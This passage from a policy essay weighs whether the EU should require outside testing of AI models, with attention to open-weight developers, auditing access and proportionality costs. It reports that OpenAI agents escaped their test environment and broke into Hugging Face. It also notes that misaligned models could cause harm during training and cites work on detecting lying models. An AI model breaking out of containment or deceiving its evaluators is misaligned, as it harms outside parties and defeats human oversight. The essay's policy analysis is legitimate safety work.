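Developers that publish their models' parameters have an additional complaint. Hugging Face argued in March 2025 that these developers could assess cyber offence, because collaboration had lowered the cost of similar work. It said the other three specified risks were "an impossible challenge" for them, since there was no scientific consensus on how to measure those risks. It also argued that small open projects depended on published science, while large closed companies could produce something that looked like an assessment.

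Later events have weakened part of this argument. Hugging Face described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, but sixteen months later OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face also cited research finding that current models posed no immediate biological risk, which SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol have since called into question. Manipulation is still difficult to measure, which counts against any duty to assess it, including the developer's existing duty of self-assessment.

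Outside testing often costs less for open models. Evaluators can run the model on their own computers, without usage limits or a secure connection to the developer, and can share their tests and results. One group's published work on an open model can save the next group weeks. A developer that builds on a published model may also be able to use that model as a safe reference.

However, most of these savings come after release. Before release, when testing an open model matters most, the developer still has to give a few evaluators private access.

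Supporters of auditing have concentrated on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, covers only companies that keep their parameters secret. Its proposals don't transfer directly to a small open project that has little internal information to inspect. A test of the model's dangerous abilities suits such a project better than an audit of its management.

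### How the three rules fare

Outside testing generally meets the first condition, suitability, because evaluators have found flaws that developers had missed. It is less suitable for dangers that arise before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. A mandate that covered only the weeks before launch would do little about such harm. Charnock and colleagues instead recommend continuous assessments by outsiders working inside the company.

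Microsoft's conditions would be hard to justify at this step if they became a duty. According to Mougan and colleagues, a suitable measure has to pursue its aim consistently and systematically. A rule does not meet that requirement if it sends evaluators to a start-up with no biologists but exempts a very large company with a more dangerous model and many biologists.

The second condition, necessity, is the hardest for a rule requiring full tests of every model to meet. In Halden's case, combining full tests with light checks costs less than a third as much as fully testing every model and would probably reveal nearly as much. A court might still uphold the stricter rule, because judges give legislators so much leeway, but legislators would have little reason to choose it.

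Opponents can propose still lighter measures. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether they comply with the law, but it doesn't require the audit to include tests of each new model. Supervision by the AI Office costs developers less, but it usually begins after release. If a second in-house team could test models as well as outsiders, public trust would be the main reason to consider outside testing necessary.

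Necessity also affects how much access evaluators can demand. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as simulated auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make, and their size. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when measuring unfairness between groups. Deeper access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for another. Access to a single internal layer gave most of the benefit for detecting lies by language models.

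A developer worried about trade secrets could therefore sometimes offer evaluators more questions and computing power instead of deeper access. The experiments did not cover hacking or biological weapons, so they don't show which substitutions would be safe in those areas, but Goyal and colleagues offer a method for testing this.

Proportionality limits the burdens that the EU imposes but doesn't normally oblige it to impose any, so a rule that requires no outside testing can't fail the proportionality test in the same way as a rule that does. Whether to require outside testing at all is mostly a political choice.

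The third condition, balance, depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose the three full evaluations of a Halden flagship cost €1.8 million and delay its release by a week, for a total cost of about €37 million including the delay. Suppose they might also prevent a cyberattack causing €10 billion of damage, roughly the estimated cost of the 2017 NotPetya attack. The tests would be worth their cost if they lowered the chance of such an attack by about 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 270. If they caused no delay, a reduction of about 1 in 5,500 would be enough.
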